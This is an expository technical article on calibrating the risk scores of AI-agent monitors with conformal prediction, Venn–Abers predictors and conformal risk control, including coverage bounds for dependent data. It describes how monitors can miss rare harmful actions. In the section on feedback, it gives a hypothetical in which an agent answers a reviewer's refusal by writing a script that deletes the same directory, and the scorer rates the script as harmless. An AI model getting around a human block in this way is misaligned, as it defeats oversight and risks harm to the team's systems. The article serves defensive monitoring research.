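# Conformal prediction for risk scoring under dependent sequential data

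## Risk scores for agent actions and how conformal prediction calibrates them

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts a margin of error around a model's prediction. The user picks a probability, say 90%, and the method returns an interval that contains the true value with at least that probability. The method works with any model, though an inaccurate one produces wide intervals. The only real condition is that past and future cases be exchangeable, which means roughly that their order carries no information. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the method to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998. They credit split conformal prediction, the version most people now use, which takes less computation, to Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002.

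Conformal prediction could be used to monitor AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a file editor or a command line. Monitoring software often scores each step an agent takes by how dangerous it looks. This score is a prediction, sometimes a poor one, and conformal prediction can attach a margin of error to it. The difficulty is that each step responds to what came before, so the order of the steps carries information.

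### A coding agent and its audited tool calls

Suppose a software team lets a coding agent work in its repositories and asks it to fix a failing login test. The agent reads files, edits some of them, runs the tests, installs a package and pushes a branch. Each step, whether a tool call, a file edit or a message, is an action. The whole sequence of actions and observations on one task is a run, which papers often call a trajectory. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a guard model to judge what agents do, formalizes this process. At step t, the agent proposes an action, receives an observation after the action executes, and keeps the earlier action–observation pairs as its history. The same guard can judge a proposed action before it executes or diagnose a finished run. The team in this example reviews its agent's work at both points.

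Before an action executes, a monitor gives it a risk score between 0 and 1, where higher means riskier. Monitors produce this score in different ways. In *SafeHarness* (2026), a security architecture for agents, a language model uses the tool call and some context to label the call "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain". A safe call scores 0.15 and proceeds, an unsafe call scores 0.85 and is blocked, and an uncertain call scores 0.55 and goes to a slower check to determine whether the user's intent or a planted malicious instruction caused it. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combines hand-written rules with a separate semantic scorer. The rules check the tool's name, its arguments, patterns that resemble passwords or personal data, and any external target, while the scorer evaluates the call in the context of the workflow so far.

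Escalating an action or a run means holding it and passing it to a human or a stronger reviewer. Escalation is rarely the only option. For example, *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) also lets the agent continue, retrieve its evidence again, call a safer tool or abstain. It applies conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction that bounds the expected value of a chosen loss.

Some days later a reviewer looks at what the action did and records its audited severity, from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst harm on the team's scale. Some audits record only a yes-or-no harm label. For a graded scale, the team could start from the rubric in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), a paper on agents that quit when a task looks unsafe. The rubric has five verdicts on the tool calls an agent has executed, worth 3 points for almost certainly no risk, 2 for possible mild risk, 1 for either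 likely mild or possible severe risk, and 0 for likely severe risk. Subtracting the points from 3 and dividing by 3 gives severities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The rubric is an imperfect fit because it grades all the calls of a run together and mixes how bad an outcome is with how likely it is, but it shows how coarse an audited severity can be.

Audits are slow and take up reviewers' time, so the team has a risk score for every action but a severity for only a small share of them. The amount to audit has also grown. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with its models, found that its coding agent, Claude Code, now works on its own for longer.

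The three SafeHarness values are constants that the designers assigned to three words without using incident counts, so a score of 0.30 may mean very little. One remedy is to rescale scores until they match observed frequencies on average. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) does this for a gate that decides when a small local model should hand a step to a larger one, but acknowledges that good average calibration is a different and weaker property than a conformal guarantee. Conformal prediction leaves the score unchanged and reports a margin based on how far past scores were from the audit results that followed.

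### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The team divides its audited actions into two parts and proceeds as follows.

1. Fit the scorer on one part. The result is a function f that takes what the monitor can see of an action, x, and returns a score f(x), treated as a prediction of the audited severity y. After this step the scorer no longer changes.
2. Apply the scorer to the other part, the calibration set, which holds n audited actions that played no role in the fitting. For each one compute the absolute error |y − f(x)|.
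3. Choose the miss rate α that is acceptable. Sort the n errors and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error q.
4. For a new action, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

Suppose the calibration set holds n = 99 actions and the team accepts a miss rate of α = 0.1. Then k = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90. If the 90th smallest of the 99 errors is 0.20, every new score gets a margin of 0.20 on either side. If the agent proposes a command that deletes a build directory and the monitor scores it 0.30, the interval for its audited severity is [0.10, 0.50]. A harmless-looking file read with a score of 0.05 gets [−0.15, 0.25], which the team can trim to [0, 0.25] without losing coverage, because severity is never below zero.

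The n+1 in the formula can change the result when there are few cases. With 20 cases, the plain 90% point of the errors is the 18th smallest, which gives coverage (the probability that the interval contains the outcome) of 18/21, about 86%. The conformal rule takes the 19th smallest and gives coverage of 19/21, a little over 90%. With 99 cases, both rules take the 90th smallest error.

The same formula sets a minimum size for the calibration set. With 8 audited actions and α = 0.1, k is ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there are only eight errors. By convention q is then infinite, and the interval is the full range from 0 to 1, which is always correct but uninformative. With nine actions q is finite and equals the largest of the nine errors. In general n must be at least 1/α − 1, so 95% intervals require 19 audited actions and 99% intervals require 99. At that minimum, the largest calibration error alone determines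 the width of all later intervals, which is undesirable in a monitor.

The intervals' validity does not depend on the scorer's quality, but a better scorer gives narrower intervals. If the monitor returned 0.5 for every action and nearly all audits found no harm, nearly all errors would equal 0.5. Every interval would then be [0, 1], which is valid but useless.

The margin can also vary by action. It depends on the nonconformity score, which measures how badly an outcome fits the prediction, and Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the choice of score the most important practical decision in conformal prediction. With the absolute error as the score, reading a file and running a deployment script both get ±0.20, though the scorer's errors are presumably much larger for the script. An alternative score divides each error by σ(x), an estimate of the usual error size for that sort of action,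 also fitted on the first part of the data. The interval becomes f(x) ± q·σ(x), which is wide for deployment scripts and narrow for file reads, with the same overall coverage.

Reusing the calibration set breaks the guarantee. If the team fits the scorer on the same 99 actions, the errors on them will be smaller than the errors on new actions, and q will be too small. An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a subtler example, in which someone chooses whichever of two finished models has the lower error on the calibration set and then computes q from that same set. The 90% guarantee no longer holds in that case either. Full conformal prediction needs no separate calibration set, but it refits the model once for every possible value of the unknown outcome, and few people have enough compute to do that with a large model.

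### Exchangeability and the proof of coverage

A list of random observations is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. In the example, each observation is an action paired with its audited severity. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite list are also exchangeable, but they are not independent, because each draw changes which items remain for later draws.

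Exchangeable observations can be dependent, as long as their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no observations, in which "no, no" and "yes, yes" each have probability 1/8 and the two mixed outcomes each have probability 3/8. If the first observation is "no", the probability that the second is "yes" rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so the two are dependent. They are still exchangeable, because swapping them leaves every probability unchanged. Dependence that fades with distance breaks exchangeability. If the severity of one action resembles that of the next action more than that of an action fifty steps later, reordering the actions changes their joint distribution.

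The proof of split conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is short. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the errors on the calibration set and Eₙ₊₁ the error on the new action, which is unknown until the audit. We assume for now that no two errors are equal.

The interval contains the audited severity exactly when Eₙ₊₁ ≤ q, where q is the k-th smallest of E₁, …, Eₙ. This is equivalent to Eₙ₊₁ having rank at most k when all n+1 errors are sorted from smallest to largest. If Eₙ₊₁ ≤ q, at most k−1 of the other errors are smaller than it, so its rank is at most k. If Eₙ₊₁ > q, at least k of the others are smaller, so its rank is at least k+1.

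Because the n+1 errors are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1.

Hence the probability of coverage is k/(n+1), and since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, this is at least 1−α.

The proof uses exchangeability only to show that the new error is equally likely to take any rank. The rest is counting, which holds for any n+1 distinct numbers. In the example, the new error is one of 100, and the interval misses if that error is among the ten largest, which has probability 10/100 under exchangeability. If the agent has since moved on to work where the scorer does worse, the new error is more likely than that to be among the ten largest, and the proof no longer bounds the probability of a miss.

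Ties among the errors can only raise coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1), so the intervals are no wider than the scorer's errors require. With ties the excess can be larger, and ties are likely in agent monitoring. A scorer with the three SafeHarness values, checked against the four severities from the rubric above, can make only eight different absolute errors. Many of the 99 calibration errors would share the value q, and a nominal 90% interval might cover 95% or more because no possible error lies between q and the next smaller value.

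If the team picks 100 actions at random from last month's log, those 100 are exchangeable, however strongly the actions in the log depend on one another. An interval calibrated on 99 of them will therefore cover the hundredth with probability at least 0.9. This guarantee doesn't extend to the agent's next live action, which is not a random draw from that log. A coverage test on randomly held-out log entries will come out near 90% even where coverage on live actions is far lower, so the team has to calibrate on earlier actions and test on later ones.

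### What the 90% is an average over

The guarantee averages over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new action. If many teams each used their own 99 audited actions to compute an interval for one new action, at least 90% of them would find the new action's audited severity inside their interval. A single team, however, computes one q from one calibration set and applies it to thousands of actions. Its long-run coverage may be higher or lower than 90%, and scoring more actions does not correct this, because the same q applies to all of them.

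Angelopoulos and colleagues work out exactly how this coverage varies for independent draws from one distribution. Let F(e) be the probability that the error on a new action is at most e. Given the calibration set, coverage is F(q). If the errors have a continuous distribution, the values F(E₁), …, F(Eₙ) are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and F(q) is the k-th smallest of them. With n = 99 and k = 90, F(q) has a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with mean 0.90 and standard deviation √(0.1 × 0.9/101), or about 0.03.

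So a team with 99 audited actions could easily get real coverage of 87% or 93%. About 6% of calibration sets of this size produce coverage below 85%. With 999 actions, the standard deviation of coverage falls to about 0.01. A team that cannot pay for so many audits can instead widen its intervals by taking the 94th smallest error in place of the 90th, which gives coverage of at least 90% with probability about 0.94. These figures hold only if the draws are independent. Exchangeability alone is enough for the average over calibration sets, but it does not ensure that the errors in a particular set will be close to their true distribution.

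The 90% is also an average over kinds of action, which gives the team more reason to worry. Suppose that 80% of the agent's actions are file reads and 20% are shell commands. If the intervals cover 97% of the reads and 62% of the commands, overall coverage is still 90% (0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.90). The guarantee holds, but coverage is poor for shell commands, the actions that can do damage.

When there are only a few kinds of action, the team can fix this by computing a separate q for each kind from the calibration actions of that kind. Coverage is then at least 1−α within every kind, and exchangeability is still the only assumption. But each kind has to meet the minimum size by itself. If only 5 of the 99 audited actions are database migrations, the interval for the next migration is the full range from 0 to 1. The team can audit more migrations or merge them with another kind of action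 it considers similar. If it merges them, coverage is again guaranteed only on average, though over a smaller group than all actions.

This repair does not extend to every detail of an action. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when an action's features vary continuously, no method, including conformal prediction, can guarantee a coverage level such as 90% for each feature value unless it makes assumptions about the distribution or returns uninformative sets.

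### Why an agent's actions are not exchangeable

The equal-ranks step of the proof fails for the coding agent for several reasons. The agent chooses each action based on its earlier outputs, so errors at different steps are correlated, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out. One misread configuration file at step 3 can lead to a string of bad edits from step 4 on, all underrated by the scorer for the same reason. The scores also depend on history, since the SafeHarness judge reads up to five previous steps along with the call. Pan and colleagues deliberately model this dependence by letting the risk of the next step depend on everything the workflow has accumulated so far. Errors also cluster in time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in stock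 returns, where a calibration set from a quiet period yields a q that is too small throughout a turbulent one. For the team, the quiet period might be a month of documentation fixes and the turbulent one a hurried migration. The distribution can drift, for instance when the vendor updates the model or the team gives the agent access to a deployment tool. The team's own interventions affect the data, because nobody observes what harm a blocked action would have done, and an agent will try something else after a reviewer refuses its command. The loss of coverage depends on how quickly the dependence fades and how far the distribution moves.

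## What a calibrated interval says about the risk of an action

Suppose for now that the team's audited actions are exchangeable with the next one, so the 90% guarantee holds. In the earlier example, the monitor scored a command that deletes a build directory at 0.30, and the interval was [0.10, 0.50]. This interval is a range for the severity that the audit will record, not for the probability of harm. A command might do nothing 98% of the time and destroy the production database the other 2%. Its chance of harm is 2%, and its audited severity will be either 0 or 1. The interval [0, 0.1] would contain that severity 98% of the time but exclude the severity of 1 recorded when the database is destroyed.

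People use "calibrated risk" for at least three quantities. In this section, X is what the monitor can see of an action, and Y is the audit result.

- An interval for the severity contains Y with probability at least 1 − α. Split conformal prediction provides this.
- An interval for the probability of harm contains π(X) with probability at least 1 − α, where π(x) is the chance that an action with features x turns out harmful. An audit never reveals π(x), only whether harm occurred.
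- A bound on expected harm applies to a rule for allowing or holding actions. It keeps the average loss under that rule below a chosen level.

A reviewer deciding whether to hold a command would usually want the probability of harm, which is the hardest of these to obtain.

### Rare harm and calibration by outcome

Suppose the audit records only whether each action was harmful, and 2% of actions are. Conformal prediction then returns a set of labels for each action: {harmless}, {harmful}, both or neither. With α = 0.1, a monitor could return {harmless} for every action. It would cover 98% of outcomes, above the 90% target, but miss every harmful action.

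Split conformal prediction can meet its average coverage target while missing many harmful actions. The error is f(x) for a harmless action and 1 − f(x) for a harmful one. Harmless actions make up nearly all of the calibration set, so they largely determine the error threshold q. If q is 0.20, the set includes "harmful" only for actions that score 0.80 or more. Every harmful action with a lower score is a miss, but harmful actions are rare enough that all of these misses can fit within a 10% overall miss rate. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (2026) warns that average coverage can lead to rare labels "being essentially ignored".

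Only a very small α guarantees a low miss rate among harmful actions. Because these are 2% of all actions, an overall miss rate of α allows a miss rate of up to α/0.02 among them. At α = 0.01, the sets can miss up to half of the harmful actions. To guarantee that they miss at most 10%, α must be 0.002, which requires at least 499 audited actions.

The better repair is to calibrate separately on harmful and harmless cases, just as the team could do for each kind of action. The team computes one threshold from the errors of the harmful actions in its calibration set and another from the errors of the harmless ones. A new action's set includes "harmful" if 1 − f(x) is no larger than the first threshold, and "harmless" if f(x) is no larger than the second. The team doesn't need to know the action's true label, because it tests both. If the action is harmful, the set includes "harmful" with probability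 at least 1 − α, by the same ranking argument as before.

The minimum calibration set size now applies to the harmful cases, so at least 9 are needed for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01. With fewer, every prediction set includes "harmful", as *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) explains. If 2% of actions are harmful, finding 9 harmful cases takes about 450 random audits, and finding 99 takes about 4,950.

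Nine cases are enough for the guarantee, but the threshold is unstable because it depends entirely on the lowest-scoring harmful action. If the draws are independent, about 13% of such calibration sets (0.8⁹) give less than 80% coverage of harmful actions. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) also describes thresholds for rare classes as noisy and the resulting sets as often too large.

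The team can add past incidents to reach nine harmful cases sooner, because the share of harmful cases in the calibration set need not match their share in live use. The added cases must resemble the harmful actions the agent will take. If the team has audited only high-scoring actions, its harmful cases will have unusually high scores, and the threshold will be too high to catch harmful actions with low scores.

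High coverage of harmful actions doesn't make a flagged action likely to be harmful. Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful and the prediction sets flag about 18 of them. If 30% of the 980 harmless actions also score above the threshold, they add 294 flags, and fewer than 6% of the flagged actions are harmful.

A team that distinguishes types of harm, such as leaked passwords and deleted data, needs nine cases of each. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) groups classes with similar nonconformity scores and calibrates once per group. On four image datasets with up to 1,000 classes, this typically gave better coverage within classes than existing methods. It may not help with the rarest harms. As *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* describes the method, a class with too few cases to join a group gets a threshold from the whole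 calibration set, which for the team again means harmless actions.

A weaker target is macro-coverage, the unweighted average of the coverage in each class. If the only classes are harmless and harmful, 90% macro-coverage allows 100% coverage for harmless actions and 80% for harmful ones, but neither class can fall below 80%.

### Why intervals for the probability of harm stay wide

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, shows that an interval for π(x) can be distribution-free, meaning valid whatever distribution the data come from, only if it is wide. Auditing more actions narrows the interval only up to a point.

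No two actions are exactly alike, so each one reveals a single label. Suppose every action has a 2% chance of harm. The logs would look the same if instead 2% of actions were certain to cause harm, the rest were certain not to, and no pattern distinguished them. But in the second case the probability of harm π(x) is always 0 or 1, so a valid interval must usually contain one of those values. Barber proves more generally that a distribution-free interval for the probability of harm must also contain the harm label with probability at least 1 − α.

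When harm is rare, an interval can easily contain 0, but it must also allow for other levels of risk. If one action in eight had a 16% chance of harm and the rest had none, the average would still be 2% and the logs would look the same. An interval that always left out 16% would then have coverage of only 87.5%.

By considering all such cases, Barber derives the minimum average length. If the true probability is the same value t ≤ 1/2 for every action, and α is below 1/2, the minimum is

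- t/(2α) when t ≤ α, and
- 1 − α/(2t) when t > α.

For a 2% chance of harm and α = 0.1, the average interval length is at least 0.1, five times the probability of harm. Using 99% intervals instead raises this minimum to 0.75. For a 50% chance of harm and α = 0.1, the minimum is 0.9. These minimums do not depend on the number of audited actions.

The interval that achieves the minimum of 0.1 starts at 0 and ends at a random number between 0 and 0.2. That number is above 0.02 exactly 90% of the time, but it carries no information about the action because it comes from a random number generator.

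The theorem requires that no exact set of features has positive probability. An agent's actions nearly meet this condition, because a tool call together with its full history almost never repeats. The bounds apply only to yes-or-no labels, and Barber leaves open how short the intervals can be for the mean of a graded severity.

### Grouping the scores

Estimating the harm rate among all actions with the same score, a less detailed quantity than π(x), doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) shows that if the score can take any value in some range, a distribution-free interval for that rate still has an average width of at least 0.5 − α for some distribution, or 0.4 at α = 0.1.

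The same obstacle affects Platt scaling and temperature scaling, two popular ways to turn scores into probabilities. Both fit a smooth curve with one or two parameters. The curve always maps different scores to different probabilities, so no amount of data can guarantee calibration for every distribution. These methods can still work well when the data follow the curve.

What does work is a finite number of score groups. The SafeHarness monitor already has only three scores. Suppose the team runs it for a month without blocking anything and audits 999 randomly chosen actions, of which 20 turn out harmful. With B groups, Gupta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the true harm rate of every group is within

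√(2V ln(3B/α)/N) + 3 ln(3B/α)/N

of the observed rate, where N is the number of audited actions in the group and V is the variance of their labels. With B = 3 and α = 0.1, the formula gives these intervals:

| Score | Audited | Harmful | Observed rate | Interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 900 | 9 | 1% | 0% to 3.5% |
| 0.55 | 80 | 4 | 5% | 0% to 29% |
| 0.85 | 19 | 7 | 37% | 0% to 100% |

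The formula gives wider intervals than necessary for small groups. An exact binomial interval for the middle group, with the 10% error split evenly among the three groups, runs from about 1% to 13%. Both kinds of interval shrink as the team audits more actions. With 10,000 audited actions in a group and an observed rate of 2%, the formula gives a margin of about 0.6 percentage points.

However, the 1% rate is an average over all 900 actions that scored 0.15, which are probably mostly file reads with a few shell commands among them.

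### Venn–Abers predictors

A Venn–Abers predictor gives two probabilities of harm for each action instead of one. It uses isotonic regression, which estimates the harm rate at each score while requiring that the rate never fall as the score rises. If a group has a lower observed rate than the group scored just below it, the method merges the two.

*Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) describes an efficient version. For a new action, the team adds its score to the calibration set with the label "harmless" and fits the regression, which gives p₀. Repeating the fit with the label "harmful" gives p₁. In the table, the observed rates already rise with the score, so the regression merges no groups. A new action with a score of 0.55 gets p₀ = 4/81 and p₁ = 5/81, or 4.9% and 6.2%. An action with a score of 0.85 gets 7/20 and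 8/20, or 35% and 40%.

The number computed by assuming the correct label is perfectly calibrated, meaning that among all actions for which it takes a given value, the share that are harmful equals that value. This holds because, with the correct label, the new action is one more exchangeable case, and each value of the regression is the average label of the cases that share it. The team doesn't know which of the two numbers is calibrated until the audit arrives. *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012), which introduced the method, also shows that predictors of this general type are essentially the only way to achieve this form of validity.

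The gap between p₀ and p₁ measures how far one extra label can move the estimate, which is 1.2 percentage points in the middle group. The pair is not a confidence interval for the true rate. The rate estimated from 4 harmful cases out of 80 has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the true rate could easily lie outside the pair.

A wide gap is still a useful warning that the monitor has seen few similar scores. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022), which applies the method to language classifiers, interprets a wide gap as low confidence in the estimated probability.

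The team often needs a single number, for instance to multiply by the cost of an incident. Vovk and colleagues merge the pair into one probability. This gives up the guarantee, but in their experiments the merged probabilities were consistently more accurate than those from Platt scaling or ordinary isotonic regression. The original method handles only yes-or-no labels. *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* (Petej and Vovk, 2026) mentions a recent extension to bounded outcomes, which would include graded severity, and adds one for unbounded outcomes.

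### Conformal risk control

The team can also bound the harm its rule lets through without estimating the probability of harm for any single action. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to do this.

Suppose the rule holds an action if its score is at least 1 − λ and allows it otherwise, so a larger λ means that the rule holds more actions. For each audited action i, the team defines a loss Lᵢ(λ), the cost of applying the rule to that action. The loss must never exceed some number B, and it must never rise as λ rises. The team then picks the smallest λ for which

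(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n+1) ≤ α.

The left side is the average loss over the calibration set plus one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. If no λ satisfies the condition, the team uses the largest λ and holds every action. Under exchangeability, the expected loss on the next action is at most α. As in split conformal prediction, the expectation averages over calibration sets as well as new actions. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the procedure is exactly split conformal prediction.

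To see why the bound holds, suppose the team already knew the new action's audit result. It could then find λ′, the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n+1 actions is at most α. The new action is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so its expected loss at λ′ is at most α.

In reality the team doesn't know the new loss, so it uses B, which is at least as large. Any λ that satisfies the corrected condition therefore also satisfies the condition with the true loss, so the team's λ is at least λ′. Since the loss never rises with λ, the expected loss at the team's λ is also at most α.

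In one of the paper's experiments, a model marked polyps in medical images, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the target, but many individual splits must have exceeded it.

### The loss "harmful and allowed"

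For the coding agent, a natural loss is 1 if an action is harmful and the rule allows it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the team has audited 999 actions, found 5 harmful ones, and set a risk target of 1%. If the rule allows everything, the losses add up to 5, and the corrected risk is (5 + 1)/1,000 = 0.6%. This is below the target, so the procedure may allow every action.

The guarantee is correct, since only about 0.5% of actions are harmful, but it isn't what the team wanted from a monitor. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a month, a 1% target allows the rule to let through an average of 100 harmful actions a month.

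A stricter target requires the rule to hold some of the harmful calibration actions. At a target of 0.3%, it can allow at most two of the five, and at 0.1% it must hold all five. Below 0.1%, no λ satisfies the condition with only 999 audited actions, so the rule holds every action.

To limit the share of harmful actions that get through, the team should apply the procedure to the harmful cases alone. With five harmful cases, the corrected risk is at least 1/6, even if the rule holds back all five. The team therefore cannot meet a 10% target with five cases and again needs at least nine.

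The loss can also be an action's audited severity if the rule allows the action, and 0 if it doesn't. If the five harmful actions had severities of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, allowing everything would give a corrected risk of about 0.0037. The bound then applies to average severity, and many small harms can raise that average as much as one disaster.

Reviewers' time is harder to include in the loss. Suppose holding a harmless action adds a loss of 0.1. The loss on harmless actions then rises with λ, so the loss is no longer monotone and the proof fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in the 2022 paper that without monotonicity the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. They suggest replacing each loss with the largest value it takes at the current λ or any larger one. This restores the guarantee but is useful only if the original loss was nearly monotone. Here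 it would assign every harmless action a loss of 0.1 at every λ, so no λ could meet a target much below 0.1.

The 2022 paper also proposes averaging the losses before taking the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) points out that this never gives a higher risk curve than taking the maximum first, but the 2022 paper proves that it controls risk only as the number of calibration cases goes to infinity.

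*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the monotonicity assumption with stability, which roughly means that adding the new action to the calibration set would hardly change that action's loss under the chosen rule. Monotone losses are perfectly stable in this sense, and the original guarantee is a special case. For a loss that includes reviewers' time, the team would have to show that its own procedure is stable.

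## How much coverage is lost when observations depend on each other

### Dependence, drift and feedback

An agent's log can fail to be exchangeable because of temporal dependence, drift or feedback. A larger calibration set helps only with temporal dependence.

Temporal dependence can exist even in a stationary process, where a stretch of any given length has the same joint distribution whenever it occurs. For example, when the coding agent misreads a configuration file, neighbouring errors resemble each other. But if the agent gets the same mix of tasks every month, that misreading is as likely in June as in March.

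Drift means that the distribution itself changes. Stocker and colleagues distinguish abrupt, gradual and periodic changes. For the coding agent, examples could be a new model version from the vendor, a codebase that slowly moves from Python to Rust, and deployments that happen only on Fridays.

Feedback occurs when the agent's or the monitor's choices change later data. Suppose a reviewer refuses a command that deletes a directory. The agent then writes a short script that deletes the same directory, and the scorer rates the script as an ordinary file edit. The agent would not have written the script without the refusal. Feedback creates dependence and often drift. It also means that a log collected under one threshold doesn't show what the agent would do under another.

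### Mixing time and the square-root bound

Statisticians often measure temporal dependence with the β-mixing coefficient β(a), which compares the process up to now with the process from a steps ahead onwards. It is the largest difference, over all events, between an event's actual probability and its probability if these two parts were independent. This is called the total variation distance between the two distributions. A process is β-mixing if β(a) falls to zero as the gap a grows.

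Suppose the scorer has two states, one for familiar inputs and one for unfamiliar inputs, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 from one action to the next. If its errors depend only on that state and on independent noise, the coefficient β(a) for actions a steps apart is at most ½ × 0.8ᵃ. This bound is 0.4 for adjacent actions, about 0.05 at ten steps and 0.006 at twenty. The mixing time is the gap at which β(a) falls below a chosen cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.05, the mixing time here is at most 11 actions.

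Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022) prove in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* that ordinary split conformal prediction stays approximately valid for stationary β-mixing data. Their proof cuts the calibration set into blocks longer than the mixing time. Alternate blocks are then nearly independent of each other, so n observations carry about as much information as n/(mixing time) independent ones. The share of calibration errors below a given level therefore differs from the true probability by on the order of √(mixing time/n), and coverage falls by at most about that much, up to logarithmic factors. The blocks appear only in the proof, so the procedure for computing intervals does not change.

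In simulations with a 90% target, coverage fell much less than this bound allows. In one simulation, which used a noisy two-state process like the one above, coverage stayed above 89% even under strong dependence and fell below 88% only when the probability of staying in a state exceeded 0.999. In another simulation, each value was λ times the previous one plus noise. Coverage was above 89% for λ up to 0.99, but only 81% at λ = 0.999 and 77% at λ = 0.9999. At λ = 0.999, a shock takes about 700 steps to lose half its effect.

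### The switch coefficient

Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why the loss is usually so small. They start with an experiment in which each prediction error is the sum of the latest t + 1 independent normal shocks, so errors more than t steps apart are independent. Averaged over a million trials per plotted point, coverage met the 90% target at t = 0 and fell short for every larger t. The shortfall appeared to be proportional to t/n, where n is the size of the calibration set, so doubling n would halve it.

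To prove a bound of this kind, they introduce the switch coefficient. Take the sequence of n + 1 nonconformity scores, with the new action's score last, and choose a position j and a gap τ. Then form two shorter sequences, each with τ scores deleted:

- The original order is kept, but a block of τ scores just before the last j is missing.
- The first j scores move to the end, the next τ are missing, and the rest come first.

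With ten scores, j = 3 and τ = 5, the two sequences are scores (1, 2, 8, 9, 10) and scores (9, 10, 1, 2, 3). If j is too large to leave two blocks, each sequence is a single unbroken stretch, one ending at the new score and the other at score j. The switch coefficient Ψ(j, τ) is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two sequences. It is zero for exchangeable scores and small for a stationary process whose dependence fades within τ steps, because both sequences then consist of two nearly independent blocks with the same distributions.

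The gap makes the coefficient useful for time series. Earlier bounds, developed for weighted methods, are based on swapping two individual observations, and an observation moved away from its neighbours can look out of place.

The main theorem, for a scorer that is fixed in advance and looks at one action at a time, is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − min over τ of [τ/(n+1) + Ψ̄(τ)],

where Ψ̄(τ) is the average of Ψ(j, τ) over all n + 1 positions j. The argument extends the ranking proof for exchangeable data. Let k again be (n+1)(1−α) rounded up.

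1. If the interval misses, at least k calibration scores are below the new score.
2. After the deletion of τ calibration scores, at least k − τ of the remaining ones are still below it.
3. Switching the blocks puts score j in last place instead of the new score. This changes the probability of the event in step 2 by at most Ψ(j, τ).
4. As j runs from 1 to n + 1, every score takes last place once. At most n + 1 − k + τ scores can have k − τ or more others below them, so the average probability after switching is at most α + τ/(n+1).

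Adding the average switch coefficient gives the theorem.

For a stationary process, Ψ(j, τ) is at most twice the mixing coefficient across a gap of τ deleted observations. In the moving-average experiment, that coefficient is zero once τ reaches t, so the loss is at most t/(n+1). The table compares the two orders for a mixing time of 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Calibration actions | √(mixing time/n) | mixing time/n |
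|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

With 1,000 audited actions, the square-root bound guarantees that a 90% interval covers only about 80% of outcomes, while the newer bound guarantees about 89%. The square root arises because Oliveira and colleagues first show that a calibration set is very likely to be representative. Average coverage doesn't require this, since calibration sets that give too much coverage offset those that give too little.

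In the two-state example with 1,000 audited actions, the best choice is τ = 23, and the coverage loss is at most 2.8 percentage points. With 10,000 audited actions, the best choice is τ = 34, and the loss is at most 0.4 points.

Barber and Pananjady also show that the bound is sharp up to a constant. For any coverage loss b that the mixing version of the bound allows, they construct a stationary process that loses at least b(1−α)/4 in coverage, provided the observations can take infinitely many values. At α = 0.1 this is 22.5% of the bound, so the bound cannot be tightened by more than a factor of about 4.4 for all such processes. If no two scores are equal, the same bound, plus a small rounding term, limits how far coverage can exceed the target.

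### Monitors that read earlier steps

Many agent monitors, including the SafeHarness judge, take more than the current action as input. Even if the actions were exchangeable, such a monitor's errors would not be, because neighbouring scores share most of their inputs.

The theorem still applies, with the switch coefficient calculated from the scores. If the scorer reads L earlier observations, only n − L calibration scores are available. For stationary data the loss is at most

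(τ + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2β(τ),

minimized over τ, where β(τ) now refers to a gap of τ deleted observations. With n = 1,000 and L = 5, as for the SafeHarness judge, the two-state bound rises from 2.8 to 3.3 percentage points. A monitor that reads all the earlier actions of a 50-action run has L = 49, and the first term alone is then at least 5 points.

When the scorer is trained on the part of the log just before the calibration set, the first calibration actions may resemble the training data more than later actions do, so the scorer's errors on them may be unusually small. The proof therefore discards the first τ* calibration scores. This adds 2β(τ*) to the bound, plus about ατ*/n for the discarded scores. With α = 0.1, discarding 20 of 1,000 scores makes the second term about 0.2 percentage points.

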